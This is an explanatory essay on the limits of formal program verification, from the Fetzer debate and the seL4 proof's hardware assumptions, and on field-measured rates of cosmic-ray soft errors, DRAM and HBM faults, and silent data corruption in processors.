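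Murray and van Oorschot also examined a formal model of the ARM instruction set. The manufacturer's manual leaves some results "UNKNOWN" and allows them to vary from moment to moment, but the model represents every such result by one fixed constant. One could therefore almost certainly use the model to prove that a particular instruction always returns the same unknown value, and it would be foolish to rely on this in a real machine. The discrepancy is probably harmless for the proofs that were built on the model, which were meant to show that one process does not leak information to another, but it could matter for proofs of other properties.

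Nobody in the debate denied that it is a physical machine that acts, but the word "program" tends to obscure this. Barwise distinguished the program as an abstract object from its copies in particular computers. Proofs concern the abstract object, whereas Fetzer explicitly meant the copies. A copy is stored as bits, like any other data. If one of them flips, the memory may hold a different instruction, and the machine then runs a program that nobody wrote or verified.

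### Replies to the conclusion

Peter Ladkin thought he could refute Fetzer in a few lines. *Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a message to a mailing list on system safety, starts from the fact that verification compares a program with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", for example "the robot turns left or it does not turn left", then every possible behaviour satisfies it, even that of a robot whose memory is full of flipped bits. The proof takes one inference and concerns a real program on real hardware, so verification is possible in at least one case.

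This refutes the strong claim as a claim about all programs and specifications. Read literally, the fourth line of the argument is also false, and should be changed to "no proof yields an unconditional claim *that some behaviour of the machine could violate*". The change matters little in practice, since nobody would buy a controller whose specification allows it to do anything. Ladkin adds that verification is not enough for dependability, because one must also check that the specification is right.

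A more useful specification, between "true" and "the count is right", is "either the host departs from its model or the count is right." Every PC running a correct vote-counting program meets this specification, and showing this doesn't require measuring the PC. The specification also just restates the weak claim, so Ladkin's method, applied to a specification someone might care about, yields a conditional result.

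Barwise replied that Fetzer's problem belongs to all applied mathematics. A theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits it, and mathematics usually can't prove that it fits. Engineers accept this when they calculate the load on a beam. Barwise thought models of computers fit better than most because people built the machines and understand them fairly well. He accepted the theoretical limits that Fetzer described but rejected the pessimism about verification.

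Lawrence Paulson answered Fetzer in a 1989 letter written with Cohn and Michael Gordon. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares verification with theoretical physics. Newton proved propositions from his three laws of motion, and these propositions predict the motions of real planets. They are theorems about a model that fails for electrons and black holes but is accurate enough to land people on the moon. Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary.

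The comparison with physics shows that "conditional" does not imply "impossible" or "pointless", but it is less reassuring about how programs behave when the condition fails. Barwise says that if axioms are close to the facts and the world is "continuous enough", conclusions from the axioms will be close to the facts too. With Newton's laws, for example, a small error in a planet's mass produces a small error in its predicted position, at least for a while. Digital computers are not continuous in this way. One flipped bit among billions is about as small as a departure from the model can be, yet in the delivery robot it changed a steering command from 1.5 degrees to more than 42. For a computer, a "nearly right" model has to be one that is exactly right almost all the time. The quality of the model is then a probability, and the theorem provides no protection during the remaining time.

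Paulson makes a related point about testing, which deals with the real machine but may not show how it will behave in untried conditions. A driver who has tried a car on a dry road can guess how it will handle in rain, but if cars were like computers, a car that drove beautifully might explode when exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Test results are also conditional. Murray and van Oorschot point out that bombarding a program with unusual inputs gives assurance only if the program never reaches a state in use that it did not reach during the tests, which is very unlikely for any non-trivial program.

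Another objection is that Fetzer's position refutes itself, like using a rule of logic to argue that the rule is invalid. One version of this objection is that people check arguments with their brains, which are physical and make mistakes. If an unreliable host made proof impossible, nobody could prove anything, including Fetzer's conclusion. Fetzer could answer that deduction can establish his conclusion because it concerns kinds of knowledge, not the behaviour of a particular machine. But he would then have to explain why errors in the reader's brain matter less than errors in the computer. The weak claim avoids this problem because, when applied to itself, it implies only that people should be slightly less than certain of it.

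Undecidability is a separate limit, and would remain even if hosts never erred. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This rules out a universal verifier, but people can still prove a particular program correct, as Hoare did for division. An unreliable host, by contrast, affects even the easiest proof about a particular program, though the effect shrinks as hardware improves. Restricting a system to one fixed, finite machine does not prevent bits from flipping, but it makes the system's safety decidable in principle, though deciding it may be hopelessly slow.

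### A bound on the remaining doubt

The weak claim becomes more useful when it comes with numbers. Suppose that during a certain run the host behaves as the model assumes, that the proof is valid, and that the specification captures what people require of the system. The program's behaviour then meets the specification, and therefore the requirement. So the system can violate the requirement only if at least one of these three conditions fails. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which gives

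P(violation) ≤ P(host departs from the model) + P(the proof is wrong) + P(the specification misses the requirement).

Multiplying two probabilities, as for the two channels of a nuclear protection system, requires an argument that the events are independent. Adding them to bound the probability that at least one event occurs requires no such argument. If the events tend to occur together, the true probability is lower than the sum, so the bound still holds.

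Take a verified controller that has to run for 1,000 hours on the ordinary host from the previous section, which fails at 10⁻⁵ an hour. The first term is about 10⁻². Suppose that an assessor puts the chance of a mistake in the proof at 10⁻⁴ and the chance of a harmful gap in the specification at 10⁻³. (Both numbers are invented.) The total is

0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0111,

and nine-tenths of it comes from the host. A host a thousand times better would reduce the total to 0.00111, with the specification now contributing nine-tenths. The host argument is important for the first controller and almost irrelevant for the second.

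The host term grows with running time, and engineers can estimate it for random faults by counting errors in similar machines. The other two numbers are degrees of belief about a finished design, much like the probability of imperfection in Littlewood and Rushby's theory. Part of the host term is also a degree of belief, because the model may be wrong about every chip of a certain type. After Spectre, the probability that an affected processor departs from a model without speculative execution is 1. An attacker who can mount a row-hammer attack has a similar effect, regardless of the memory's average error rate.

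The bound is also pessimistic. It counts every relevant departure from the model as a violation, even though the program may overwrite a flipped bit before using it, or the flip may change a result too slightly to matter. For a large fleet over many years, some departure is almost certain, so the bound approaches 1 and stops being informative. Engineers can instead estimate what fraction of faults do harm, or write a proof whose model already includes some faults. Such a proof still requires the hardware to match the model, but that condition is easier to satisfy.

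Cryptography has examples of the other two terms. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, describes a digital signature scheme published in 2007 with a proof of security. Other researchers broke it in 2009, and the four-page proof of one theorem turned out to contain an error. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that decrypting messages in his encryption system without the key was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon noticed that the task was much easier for an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a chosen text. Rabin's proof was correct, but the stated requirement had left out this kind of attack.

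MIRI gives these two kinds of error as the reasons why no system can be "provably secure" in the strongest sense, and extends the point to AI, where the prospects for provable safety remain in dispute. Hardware failure is a third reason, since a system with a flawless proof and specification can still run on a bad memory chip. But the specification may well deserve the most attention. Barwise thought modelling a computer was "a piece of cake" compared with modelling its users, with their beliefs, desires and physical abilities.

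### What the seL4 proof assumes

seL4 is the best-known verified operating-system kernel, the core program that controls other programs' access to the processor and memory. Its developers proved that its code meets a formal specification. Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside phrases such as "unhackable" or "bug free". The second search result for the seL4 proofs was a page of frequently asked questions explaining why the proofs guarantee no such thing.

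Gerwin Klein, one of the developers, wrote in 2009 that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation". An attacker, or an engineer looking for weaknesses, can concentrate on the remaining assumptions. The hardware assumptions include that a memory cell keeps its contents until something writes to it, and that the processor executes instructions as its description says. A flipped bit in the kernel's own data breaks the memory assumption, and the theorem does not cover what the kernel does next.

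Klein told Paulson that the developers still test code inside the kernel that the proof takes as given, and configurations that the proof does not cover. They also run the kernel with other software, measure its speed, and test verified functions to check that they do what people intended. In terms of the bound, this last kind of test addresses the specification. Paulson adds that other products could also be tested for overheating or for attacks that lower the voltage, both of which concern the host.

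Some evidence suggests that the middle term is small for proofs of this kind. When other researchers tested C compilers, the bugs they found in the largely verified CompCert compiler were in its unverified parts. Paulson takes this as a sign that bugs do not turn up in verified code. This evidence can't show that a theorem means what its readers think it means. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, worked for about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

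### Proof checkers also run on hosts

For large programs, a computer usually checks the proof, so a flipped bit might also corrupt the check. In a 2005 mailing-list comment that the MIRI post quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI discussed whether an AI could prove that its changes to its own code were correct. He wrote that if an axiomatic system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, and that "there are no independent sources of failure."

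A valid logical step adds no doubt of its own, so a theorem does not become less certain as its proof gets longer. This is an important difference between proof and ordinary reasoning. If each step of an ordinary argument is only 99 percent likely to be sound, independently of the rest, the probability that every step is sound is about 90 percent for ten steps and about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for ten thousand. If a system proves a claim such as "this program never opens both valves at once", it only needs to be consistent and able to follow the program's run step by step for the claim to be true. If the program ever did open both valves at once, the system could also prove that it did, and would be inconsistent.

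Checking is a physical process, however, and its errors do accumulate. If a host errs with probability p at each step of a check, independently of the other steps, the probability of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ np,

where the approximation holds as long as np is small. With p = 10⁻¹⁵, a value chosen for the arithmetic, a check of ten steps goes wrong with probability 10⁻¹⁴ and one of ten thousand steps with probability 10⁻¹¹. The longer check is a thousand times less reliable, though either is good enough for almost any purpose. A check that takes a trillion processor operations goes wrong with a probability of about one in a thousand.

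Even this overstates the danger, because a valid proof establishes its theorem no matter what happened inside the machine that checked it. A false theorem gets through only if the proof contains a mistake and a hardware error makes the checker accept it. Most hardware errors would be more likely to crash the checker or make it reject a good proof, and people would notice both. Suppose one submitted proof in a hundred has a mistake, and the host is no more likely to err on those than on the others. The probability of accepting a bad proof because of a hardware error is then at most 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵. If a second machine repeats the check and its errors are independent of the first machine's, the probability falls to 10⁻⁸.

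Repeating a check on other machines does not catch a bug in the checker or a mistake in its rules of logic, because the same program accepts the same bad proof on every machine. Barwise recalls that logicians needed many attempts to state the usual rules correctly, especially those for "all" and "some" and for substituting one expression into another, and that many published versions were faulty. A second checker written by other people gives some protection against both problems, but separately developed programs can still fail on the same inputs.

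## Soft errors in computer memory, their causes and measured rates

When most of the remaining doubt about a verified controller comes from its host, the host's actual error rate matters. Published rates for memory differ widely. A study of Google's servers implies more than three errors an hour in a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, while a study of a supercomputer a few years later implies about one fault in 13 years. Both studies are careful, and most of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

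### From a cosmic ray to a flipped bit

A cosmic ray is usually a proton travelling at nearly the speed of light. When it enters the atmosphere, it hits the nucleus of a nitrogen or oxygen atom and knocks out protons, neutrons and other particles, which hit more nuclei further down. Charged particles lose energy to the atoms they pass, so the air stops many of them. Neutrons have no charge and lose energy only in direct collisions, so more of them get through. SRIM's *Trends in Electronic Reliability*, a page by the physicist James Ziegler, gives a ground-level neutron flux of less than one neutron per square centimetre per minute.

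Nearly all of these neutrons pass through a chip without effect. Occasionally one hits a silicon nucleus, which recoils or breaks into fragments. The charged fragments knock electrons loose from the silicon along a short track. For *Radiation-induced errors in memory chips*, Peterson fired beams of protons, neutrons and pions (short-lived particles) at memory chips. He also measured the fragments that pions produce in aluminium, a stand-in for silicon, and concluded that such fragments deposit the charge that causes the errors.

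Rauch's lecture for engineers, *Terrestrial radiation induced soft errors in integrated circuits*, explains how freed charge can flip a bit. Each loose electron leaves a "hole", a gap that behaves like a positive charge. The electric field inside the chip pulls electrons and holes apart. Some of the charge drifts away, some electrons fall back into holes, and the memory cell collects part of the rest. The bit flips if the collected charge exceeds the cell's critical charge, the smallest amount that changes its state.

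A rough calculation shows why one particle is enough. Freeing an electron in silicon takes about 3.6 electronvolts, so a fragment that loses 5 million electronvolts frees

5,000,000 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 1.4 million electrons.

Suppose a memory cell stores its bit on a 25-femtofarad capacitor charged to 1 volt, a charge of about 156,000 electrons. If losing half that charge makes the cell read wrongly, collecting only about 6 percent of the charge the fragment freed is enough to cause an error.

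Such a cell belongs to dynamic memory, or DRAM, which computers use as main memory. The capacitor leaks, so the chip reads and rewrites every cell many times a second. Refreshing does not repair a flipped bit, because the chip rewrites whatever value it reads. Static memory, or SRAM, is the faster kind used inside processors. Its cells have no storage capacitor. Each is a loop of transistors in which each half keeps the other in its current state. A particle flips the bit only if it disturbs one half enough for the other to switch before the transistors can replace the lost charge. The loop is then just as stable with the wrong value.

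As SRAM cells shrank and their voltage fell, they held less charge and became easier to upset. DRAM cells also shrank, but manufacturers worked to keep the capacitor's charge up, so a particle became less likely to hit any given bit and not much more likely to upset it if it did.

### Radioactive packaging

The first soft errors engineers encountered came from alpha particles, which consist of two protons and two neutrons. In the late 1970s, random errors appeared in Intel's 2107, an early DRAM chip. May and Woods (1979), two Intel researchers, traced such errors to small amounts of uranium and thorium in the packaging, which emit alpha particles. These particles are charged, so they free electrons in the silicon directly, but they travel such a short distance that only those emitted in or next to the chip can cause errors.

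In the same year, Ziegler and W. A. Lanford predicted in the journal *Science* that cosmic rays would cause errors in computers on the ground as well. *Field testing for cosmic ray soft errors in semiconductor memories* (O'Gorman, Ross and colleagues, 1996) reports that people believed the effect would be small in the 64-kilobit chips of the time. Rauch adds a third source, boron-10, a form of boron found in some chip materials. Its nucleus can absorb a slow neutron and split, releasing an alpha particle.

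### Memory chips underground

A flipped bit looks the same whether an alpha particle or a neutron caused it, so O'Gorman and colleagues at IBM separated the two causes by moving the same chips to places with different amounts of cosmic radiation. Rock stops the neutrons but doesn't affect the alpha particles, which come from the chip's own radioactivity.

Their clearest result concerns a commercial 4-megabit DRAM chip. They ran 864 of these chips for 4,671 hours in a two-storey building near sea level, a total of 4.04 million chip-hours, and recorded 24 errors, or 5,950 FIT per chip. They then ran the same chips for 5.07 million chip-hours in a vault under about 20 metres of rock and recorded no errors, where the earlier rate predicted about 30. If the error rate had not changed, this would happen about once in ten trillion such tests. Cosmic rays therefore caused virtually all the soft errors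 in this chip.

An older IBM chip with 288 kilobits, known as Nitetrain, needed more analysis because polonium-210 had contaminated it. Half of this isotope decays every 138 days, so the error rate fell by almost half between two measurements at the same site in Vermont. The researchers described the rate as

rate = A × 2^(−t/138 days) + B + C,

where A is the initial contribution of the polonium, B comes from longer-lived alpha sources and electronic noise, and C comes from cosmic rays. C is zero 200 metres underground. The two measurements in Vermont and one in an underground site in Kansas gave three equations for the three unknowns. Cosmic rays turned out to cause a significant share of the errors even near sea level. They were also more likely than alpha particles to flip several neighbouring bits at once, up to five in one event, which matters for error-correcting codes that can repair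 only one bit per word.

A third chip, a small 4-kilobit design, showed the role of critical charge. At full voltage it had no soft errors in nine months underground, because alpha particles from the chip itself produced less than the critical charge. Lowering the voltage made the cells easier to upset, and at 0.4 volts below full voltage the same particles began to flip bits.

Even thick shielding prevents only some soft errors. About 60 centimetres of concrete above the small chips reduced their error rate by 40 percent. A shield of wood, 19 centimetres of iron and more than 80 centimetres of concrete cut the cosmic-ray errors in Nitetrain to a third, but few robots could carry such a shield.

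### Flux, altitude and beam tests

Chips at higher altitudes have less air above them, so more neutrons reach them. Nitetrain's cosmic-ray error rate was almost 12 times as high in Leadville, Colorado, at 3.1 kilometres, as in Vermont at 0.1 kilometres. On these figures, the rate doubles roughly every 840 metres. Latitude also affects the rate, because the Earth's magnetic field deflects more of the incoming particles near the equator than near the poles. Engineers therefore need a reference point, and *Terrestrial cosmic ray intensities* (Ziegler, 1998) describes the flux in New York City in detail and lists the relative level for other major cities.

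Measuring the natural error rate is slow. The 4-megabit chip had one flip in about 19 years of operation, so IBM needed hundreds of chips and more than six months to collect 24 flips. Manufacturers usually put chips in a particle beam instead. Infineon's *Accelerated Neutron SER Testing and Calculation of Terrestrial Failure Rates* describes the procedure. Engineers read and write the memory continuously during irradiation, count the errors, measure how many neutrons arrived, and scale the error rate down to the neutron flux in New York City.

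Suppose a beam delivers 10 billion neutrons per square centimetre in an hour, and the natural flux is 10 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, a round number below SRIM's upper limit. An hour in the beam then exposes a chip to as many neutrons as a billion hours on the ground, or about 114,000 years. If the chip has 5,000 errors in that hour, its rate on the ground is 5,000 FIT (failures per billion hours).

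Natural neutrons have many different energies, and faster ones are more likely to cause an error. The full calculation multiplies the chip's sensitivity at each energy, σ(E), by the natural flux at that energy, f(E), and adds up the products:

error rate = ∫ σ(E) f(E) dE.

O'Gorman and colleagues tested this method on the chips they had measured in the field.

| Chip and place | Predicted from beam tests (FIT) | Measured in the field (FIT) |
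|---|---|---|
| Nitetrain, Vermont (0.1 km) | 77,000 | 94,000 |
| Nitetrain, Boulder (1.6 km) | 281,000 | 332,000 |
| Nitetrain, Leadville (3.1 km) | 935,000 | 1,110,000 |
| 4-megabit DRAM, near sea level | 7,330 | 5,950 |

The predictions are within 30 percent of the measurements, which is good agreement for a method that simulates a hundred thousand years of exposure in an hour. However, the method covers only cosmic rays, and JEDEC's *JESD89-3B*, the standard for these tests, warns that they cannot project the rate of alpha-particle errors, which needs a separate test. Beam tests also do not predict how often a chip will develop a permanent defect.

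### What Google's servers recorded

Servers with ECC memory log the errors they correct, so logs from a large fleet can be used to measure error rates. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, in *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (2009), used such logs from most of Google's machines between January 2006 and June 2008. Average rates were 25,000 to 75,000 FIT per megabit, depending on the type of machine, compared with 200 to 5,000 in earlier estimates, which came mostly from laboratory tests.

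At the lower figure, a machine with 16 gigabytes, or 131,072 megabits, has a rate of

131,072 × 25,000 ≈ 3.3 billion FIT,

or 3.3 errors an hour. That would be almost 80 errors a day. Yet in a given year, about two-thirds of Google's machines recorded no memory error at all. The same was true of more than nine in ten memory modules, the small circuit boards that carry the memory chips.

The average error rate can be high even though most modules have no errors, because a few modules produce nearly all of them. At 25,000 FIT per megabit, 1,000 modules of 2 gigabytes each would have about 3.6 million errors a year, but only about 80 of the modules would have any. Schroeder and colleagues found that the worst fifth of the modules with errors accounted for more than 94 percent of all errors. In this example, those 16 modules would have about 3.4 million errors a year, an average of one error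 per module every two and a half minutes. Removing them would lower the average error rate by 94 percent while leaving 984 modules in use.

Almost no module therefore has an error rate near the average. Among modules that had errors, the mean was between 20,000 and 140,000 errors a year, but the median was between 42 and 167. The formula exp(−λt), which assumes independent failures at a constant rate, is also badly wrong here. At 3.3 errors an hour, it gives an error-free day a probability of about 10⁻³⁴, yet most machines went a whole year without an error.

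A module with a corrected error was 13 to 228 times as likely as other modules to have another in the same month. Errors that the code could not correct were much rarer, affecting 1.3 percent of machines a year, and 65 to 80 percent of them followed a corrected error in the same month. But the chance of an uncorrectable error after a corrected one was still at most 2.3 percent a month, so replacing every module that had a corrected error would have meant discarding many that would have lasted.

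Schroeder and colleagues concluded that hard errors were probably the main cause of this pattern. Radiation seems an unlikely cause because a neutron that flips a bit leaves the chip undamaged, so the next neutron is no more likely to hit the same module than its neighbour. They also found that, at similar temperatures, machines with high processor use had two to three times as many errors as those with low use. A defective cell can produce an error each time a program uses it, whereas the rate of neutron strikes does not depend on processor activity.

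Busier machines had more errors even among the Google machines that scrubbed their memory whether or not a program needed it. This is good evidence, though not conclusive, that busy machines don't just discover more existing errors by reading more of their memory. The researchers had no direct measure of how often programs accessed memory. Temperature mattered little. Hotter machines had more errors, but only because they were busier.

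### Counting errors and counting faults

*A Study of DRAM Failures in the Field* (Sridharan and Liberty, 2012) analysed 11 months of error logs from Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 18,688 nodes (separate computers) and about 2.7 million DRAM chips. It counted faults rather than errors because a single fault can cause one error or thousands. One node logged a single memory error in 11 months and another logged hundreds or thousands a month, yet each had only one faulty chip, and all the errors in each node came from a single memory location.

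The second node has thousands of times as many errors as the first, but the same number of faults. Sridharan and Liberty counted faults and found a rate of 0.066 FIT per megabit, or about 66 FIT per chip.

| | Google's servers | Jaguar |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2006 to June 2008 | November 2009 to October 2010 |
| Unit of counting | Errors | Faults |
| Rate per megabit | 25,000 to 75,000 FIT | 0.066 FIT |
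| Modules affected | Over 8% a year | 1.6% in 11 months |

The error rates differ by a factor of almost 400,000 or more, but the shares of modules affected differ by a factor of only about five, and by less for comparable memory. Around 3 percent of modules had errors each year on three of Google's six types of machine, and Sridharan and Liberty considered their result in line with Google's for memory of the same generation.

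Jaguar's logs show how much the measured rate depends on whether errors or faults are counted. They contain just under 250,000 corrected errors a month, or about 130 FIT per megabit, some 2,000 times the fault rate of the same chips over the same period. The logs also undercount errors, because the software checked the hardware's error registers only once every few seconds and could miss many errors in between. The error count was also erratic, rising by 54 percent from the fourth month to the fifth while the number of chips producing errors rose by 11 percent. Changes in workload alone could account for part of such a jump.

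The fault rate is the right count for estimating how many modules to replace or how likely a healthy robot is to develop a memory problem. A robot with 16 chips like Jaguar's would have a fault about once in 108 years. Estimating how often a program without ECC would read a wrong value also requires the error rate, because a robot with one bad cell in a frequently used part of its memory might read wrong values all day.

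The distinction between faults and errors may also explain why studies disagree about the effect of age. Schroeder and colleagues found that corrected errors became more common after 10 to 18 months of use. Siddiqua, Sridharan and colleagues (2017) followed another large system for five years and found no sign of ageing in its fault rates. Both could be true if new faults arrive at a steady rate while faulty modules stay in service and keep producing errors. Google replaced a module after an uncorrectable error, so modules with correctable defects could accumulate.

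Faults also differ in how much memory they affect. About half of Jaguar's faults involved a single bit. Most of the others affected many bits, such as a whole row or column of cells or one of the chip's eight banks, which are large blocks of cells. The cause is probably a defect in circuitry that these cells share. A single defect can therefore produce the two wrong bits that defeat a simple error-correcting code, without two separate particle strikes. This is a common-cause failure inside the chip. Sridharan and Liberty calculated that Jaguar's stronger code, called chipkill because it can correct all the data from one failed chip, reduced uncorrected errors by a factor of 42 compared with the usual server code. Google's comparison of different machines gave a factor of only 3 to 8, but those machines also differed in other ways. The Jaguar calculation applied different codes to the same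 faults, so it is probably the better guide to the code's own effect.

### How many memory errors are soft

Before these studies, many engineers thought that nearly all DRAM errors were soft. Schroeder and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that only about 2 percent were hard. In *Cosmic Rays Don't Strike Twice* (2012), Hwang, Stefanovici and Schroeder examined a larger collection of logs, covering nearly 300 terabyte-years of memory (a terabyte-year is one terabyte in use for a year). According to StorageMojo's *DRAM errors soft and hard* (2012), the data came from two IBM Blue Gene supercomputers, a Canadian research cluster and 20,000 Google servers. The researchers attributed a large fraction of the errors to hardware defects. Their main clue was repeated errors at the same address, which suggest a defect because a random particle is very unlikely to hit the same cell twice.

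Sridharan and Liberty pointed out a weakness in this clue. If a neutron flips a bit and a program reads that bit a hundred times before anything overwrites it, a single soft error may produce many log entries for one address. This can happen because correcting the value on its way to the processor does not necessarily correct the copy in memory.

Jaguar's nodes scrubbed their memory every few hours, so a soft error could last for at most one scrub interval. Sridharan and Liberty used this limit to classify faults. If a chip produced errors more than one interval after its first error, they classified the fault as permanent. They counted intermittent faults as permanent because these also come from damage. If all the errors fell within one interval, they classified the fault as possibly soft.

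By this test, 28.8 percent of the faulty chips may have had soft errors and 71.2 percent had permanent faults. A chip could have had separate soft errors in different intervals, but this should have been very rare, given so few faults among millions of chips. The 28.8 percent is an upper limit because it would also include chips with an intermittent defect that appeared only once.

The limit applies only to logged faults. If a program overwrites a flipped bit before anything reads it, the flip is not logged. Particles may therefore strike memory in active use many more times than the logs show.

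Soft errors make up a much smaller share of logged errors than of faults. Jaguar developed about 130 new faults a month, of which at most about 37 were soft. If each soft error were logged once, they would make up about one in 6,700 of the 250,000 errors logged each month. Repeated reads of the same error would add log entries, but even a hundred entries for each soft error would bring the share to only 1.5 percent.

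On Jaguar, soft errors were at most about three in ten memory faults, and probably a very small share of logged errors. Cosmic rays caused only part of those soft errors, since alpha particles and electrical disturbances also cause them. IBM's vault experiment found that cosmic rays caused virtually all the soft errors in one chip of the early 1990s, but their share would be lower in chips whose packaging contains more radioactive impurities. The most direct way to measure the cosmic-ray share in a modern fleet would be to use IBM's method on a larger scale, comparing identical servers at sea level and at high altitude. Errors from cosmic-ray neutrons should be several times as common at the higher site, while defects should be about equally common at both.

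The soft-error rate of DRAM also seems to have fallen greatly. IBM's 4-megabit chip had 5,950 FIT, while Jaguar's chips held about 250 times as many bits but had at most 19 FIT of soft errors per chip. Some of the difference comes from the measurement methods, because IBM's tester read every cell continuously and Jaguar's logs omit flips that programs overwrote. Still, a decline is consistent with the physics, since DRAM cells became smaller targets for radiation while keeping most of their charge.

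Because most memory faults are permanent, a defective chip was a more likely cause of the Schaerbeek error than a cosmic ray, before any examination of the PC itself. But permanent faults tend to recur, and in Google's data more than 85 percent of corrected errors were followed by at least one more in the same month. The Belgian panel tested the PC's memory and found nothing wrong, which makes a soft error, or an intermittent defect that the test failed to trigger, more likely.

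### DDR5 and the stacked memory of AI accelerators

Newer memory chips correct some of their own errors, which makes field data harder to compare across generations. In DDR5, the current standard for main memory, each chip can repair a single wrong bit before sending out the data. Server logs therefore omit many single-bit faults, a type that made up half of all faults on Jaguar. *Cerberus* (2026), a proposal for a new error-correcting design, describes soft errors as increasingly overshadowed by permanent and intermittent faults as DRAM cells shrink. It also cites DDR5 measurements in which most errors stayed within a small region of the chip, typically up to 16 bits in one access. Both observations are consistent with the Jaguar data.

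AI accelerators mostly use High Bandwidth Memory (HBM), which stacks several DRAM chips and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon. In *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied HBM errors in the field and found that HBM has the error patterns of ordinary DRAM, but that its errors also have some new causes. Possible causes include heat and mechanical stress in the stack and defects in the vertical wires.

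Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, compare memory errors in two fleets. The 100,000 ByteDance servers with DDR4, the generation before DDR5, averaged 0.07 errors per memory chip per month, while the 15,000 Huawei accelerators with HBM2 averaged 35, about 500 times as many. They chose these two generations because neither corrects errors inside the chip, which would hide them, and they acknowledge that the machines and their workloads differed. A bigger problem is that both figures count errors rather than faulty chips. HBM delivers data much faster than DDR4, so one defective cell can produce many more errors a month, and as at Google, a few bad chips may account for most of the average. The factor of 500 is good evidence that HBM2 produced more errors, but weak evidence of how many more HBM2 chips were faulty.

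HBM3, the next generation, has stronger correction inside the chip. Some faults exceed it. Ko and colleagues give the example of a single defective driver circuit that can corrupt 32 bits in one access, when the internal code can correct only 16. While Meta was training its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 accelerators, uncorrectable HBM3 errors interrupted the work 72 times in 54 days, or once every 18 hours. For a single accelerator, that is

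72 ÷ (16,384 × 54 × 24 hours) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or about 3,400 FIT. One accelerator would run for about 34 years between such errors. Ko and colleagues convert the interruptions to 90 FIT per memory device, compared with 5,600 for HBM2 and almost zero for DDR4. The HBM3 figure comes from interrupted jobs, not from a direct count of errors, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

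*Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that, in logs from the Delta supercomputer, the memory of Nvidia accelerators was 30 times as resilient as their other hardware, with a memory error every 26,093 node-hours and a hardware error every 800. (A node-hour is one computer running for an hour.) The comparison deliberately excludes "uncontained" memory errors, which the accelerator cannot confine to the program that encountered them and which occurred every 109 node-hours. If they were included, memory would look about seven times less resilient than the other hardware.

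Operators also have fewer remedies for a bad HBM stack than for a bad server module. Phoronix's *Linux 6.9 Adding AMD MI300 Row Retirement Support For Problematic HBM Memory* quotes a patch in which AMD's developers wrote that the HBM in the MI300 accelerator has a "relatively higher error rate" and can't be replaced individually, as a module can. The patch instead lets the operating system stop using a defective row of cells. This works for lasting defects, but after a cosmic-ray flip it would retire memory that isn't defective.

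Failures in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are also harder to predict. Gu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied more than 80,000 HBM stacks in computers that train large AI models. The errors came in sudden bursts, and prediction methods that rely heavily on a stack's past errors were ineffective. At Google, by contrast, most uncorrectable errors followed a corrected error in the same month. The uncorrectable errors in the HBM stacks did tend to cluster within a bank, so location may predict them better than a stack's error history.

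## Wrong results from processors and their effect on neural networks

ECC does not catch arithmetic errors, because the memory computes its check bits from whatever value the processor delivers. If a defective adder returns 10 for 5 + 6 and a cosmic ray later flips one bit of the stored 10, ECC restores the incorrect 10.

Programs attach checksums to files and messages to detect damage, but a checksum can't reveal errors that were already in the data when it was computed. The checksum itself can also be wrong. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a processor in Alibaba's cloud that sometimes miscalculated checksums, so that a storage program kept reporting damage to its users' data. Engineers took weeks to find the cause.

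Checking arithmetic requires more than a few extra bits. The check has to repeat the calculation or use a known relation between the inputs and the result. Most programs do neither and rely on the processor to be correct.

### How many processors are defective

A modern processor has several cores, each of which can run a program. Most system software assumes that a core either works or stops. Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, reported that a few cores in Google's servers kept running but sometimes calculated wrongly, and called these cores "mercurial". Manufacturing tests had missed the defects, and often the only symptom was the wrong result. According to Wang and colleagues, a machine at Meta occasionally calculated the size of a file as zero, and a database lost files as a result.

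Google and Meta gave only rough rates of defective processors, but Alibaba's survey gives exact ones. Over 32 months, its engineers ran 633 test programs on more than a million processors and found 3.61 in every 10,000 to be defective, and the manufacturer confirmed each case. Nine in ten of these failed tests before they went into service. The rest, about 0.35 per 10,000, passed those tests and failed a later one. The rate varied more than a hundredfold between chip designs, and newer designs were no better. These figures are probably a little low, since debugging also found defects that the test programs could not detect.

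More recently, Meta (2025) reported about one silent data corruption fault per thousand devices and attributed the increase to denser silicon in AI accelerators. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog on processor design, manufacturers aim for about 100 defective parts per million in commercial chips, a tenth of the rate Meta reported, and close to none in chips for cars.

Cosmic rays seem to cause only a small share of silent corruption. Meta gives a historical rate of one fault per million devices for soft errors, a thousandth of its rate for silent corruption. It gives no time period for either figure, so the comparison is rough. The comparison may also understate the errors from defective chips, because a particle strike is over at once, while a defect can produce errors for months. According to Computer Architecture Today, reports from large operators agree on three causes: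 manufacturing defects that escaped testing, ageing, and small differences in timing between chips.

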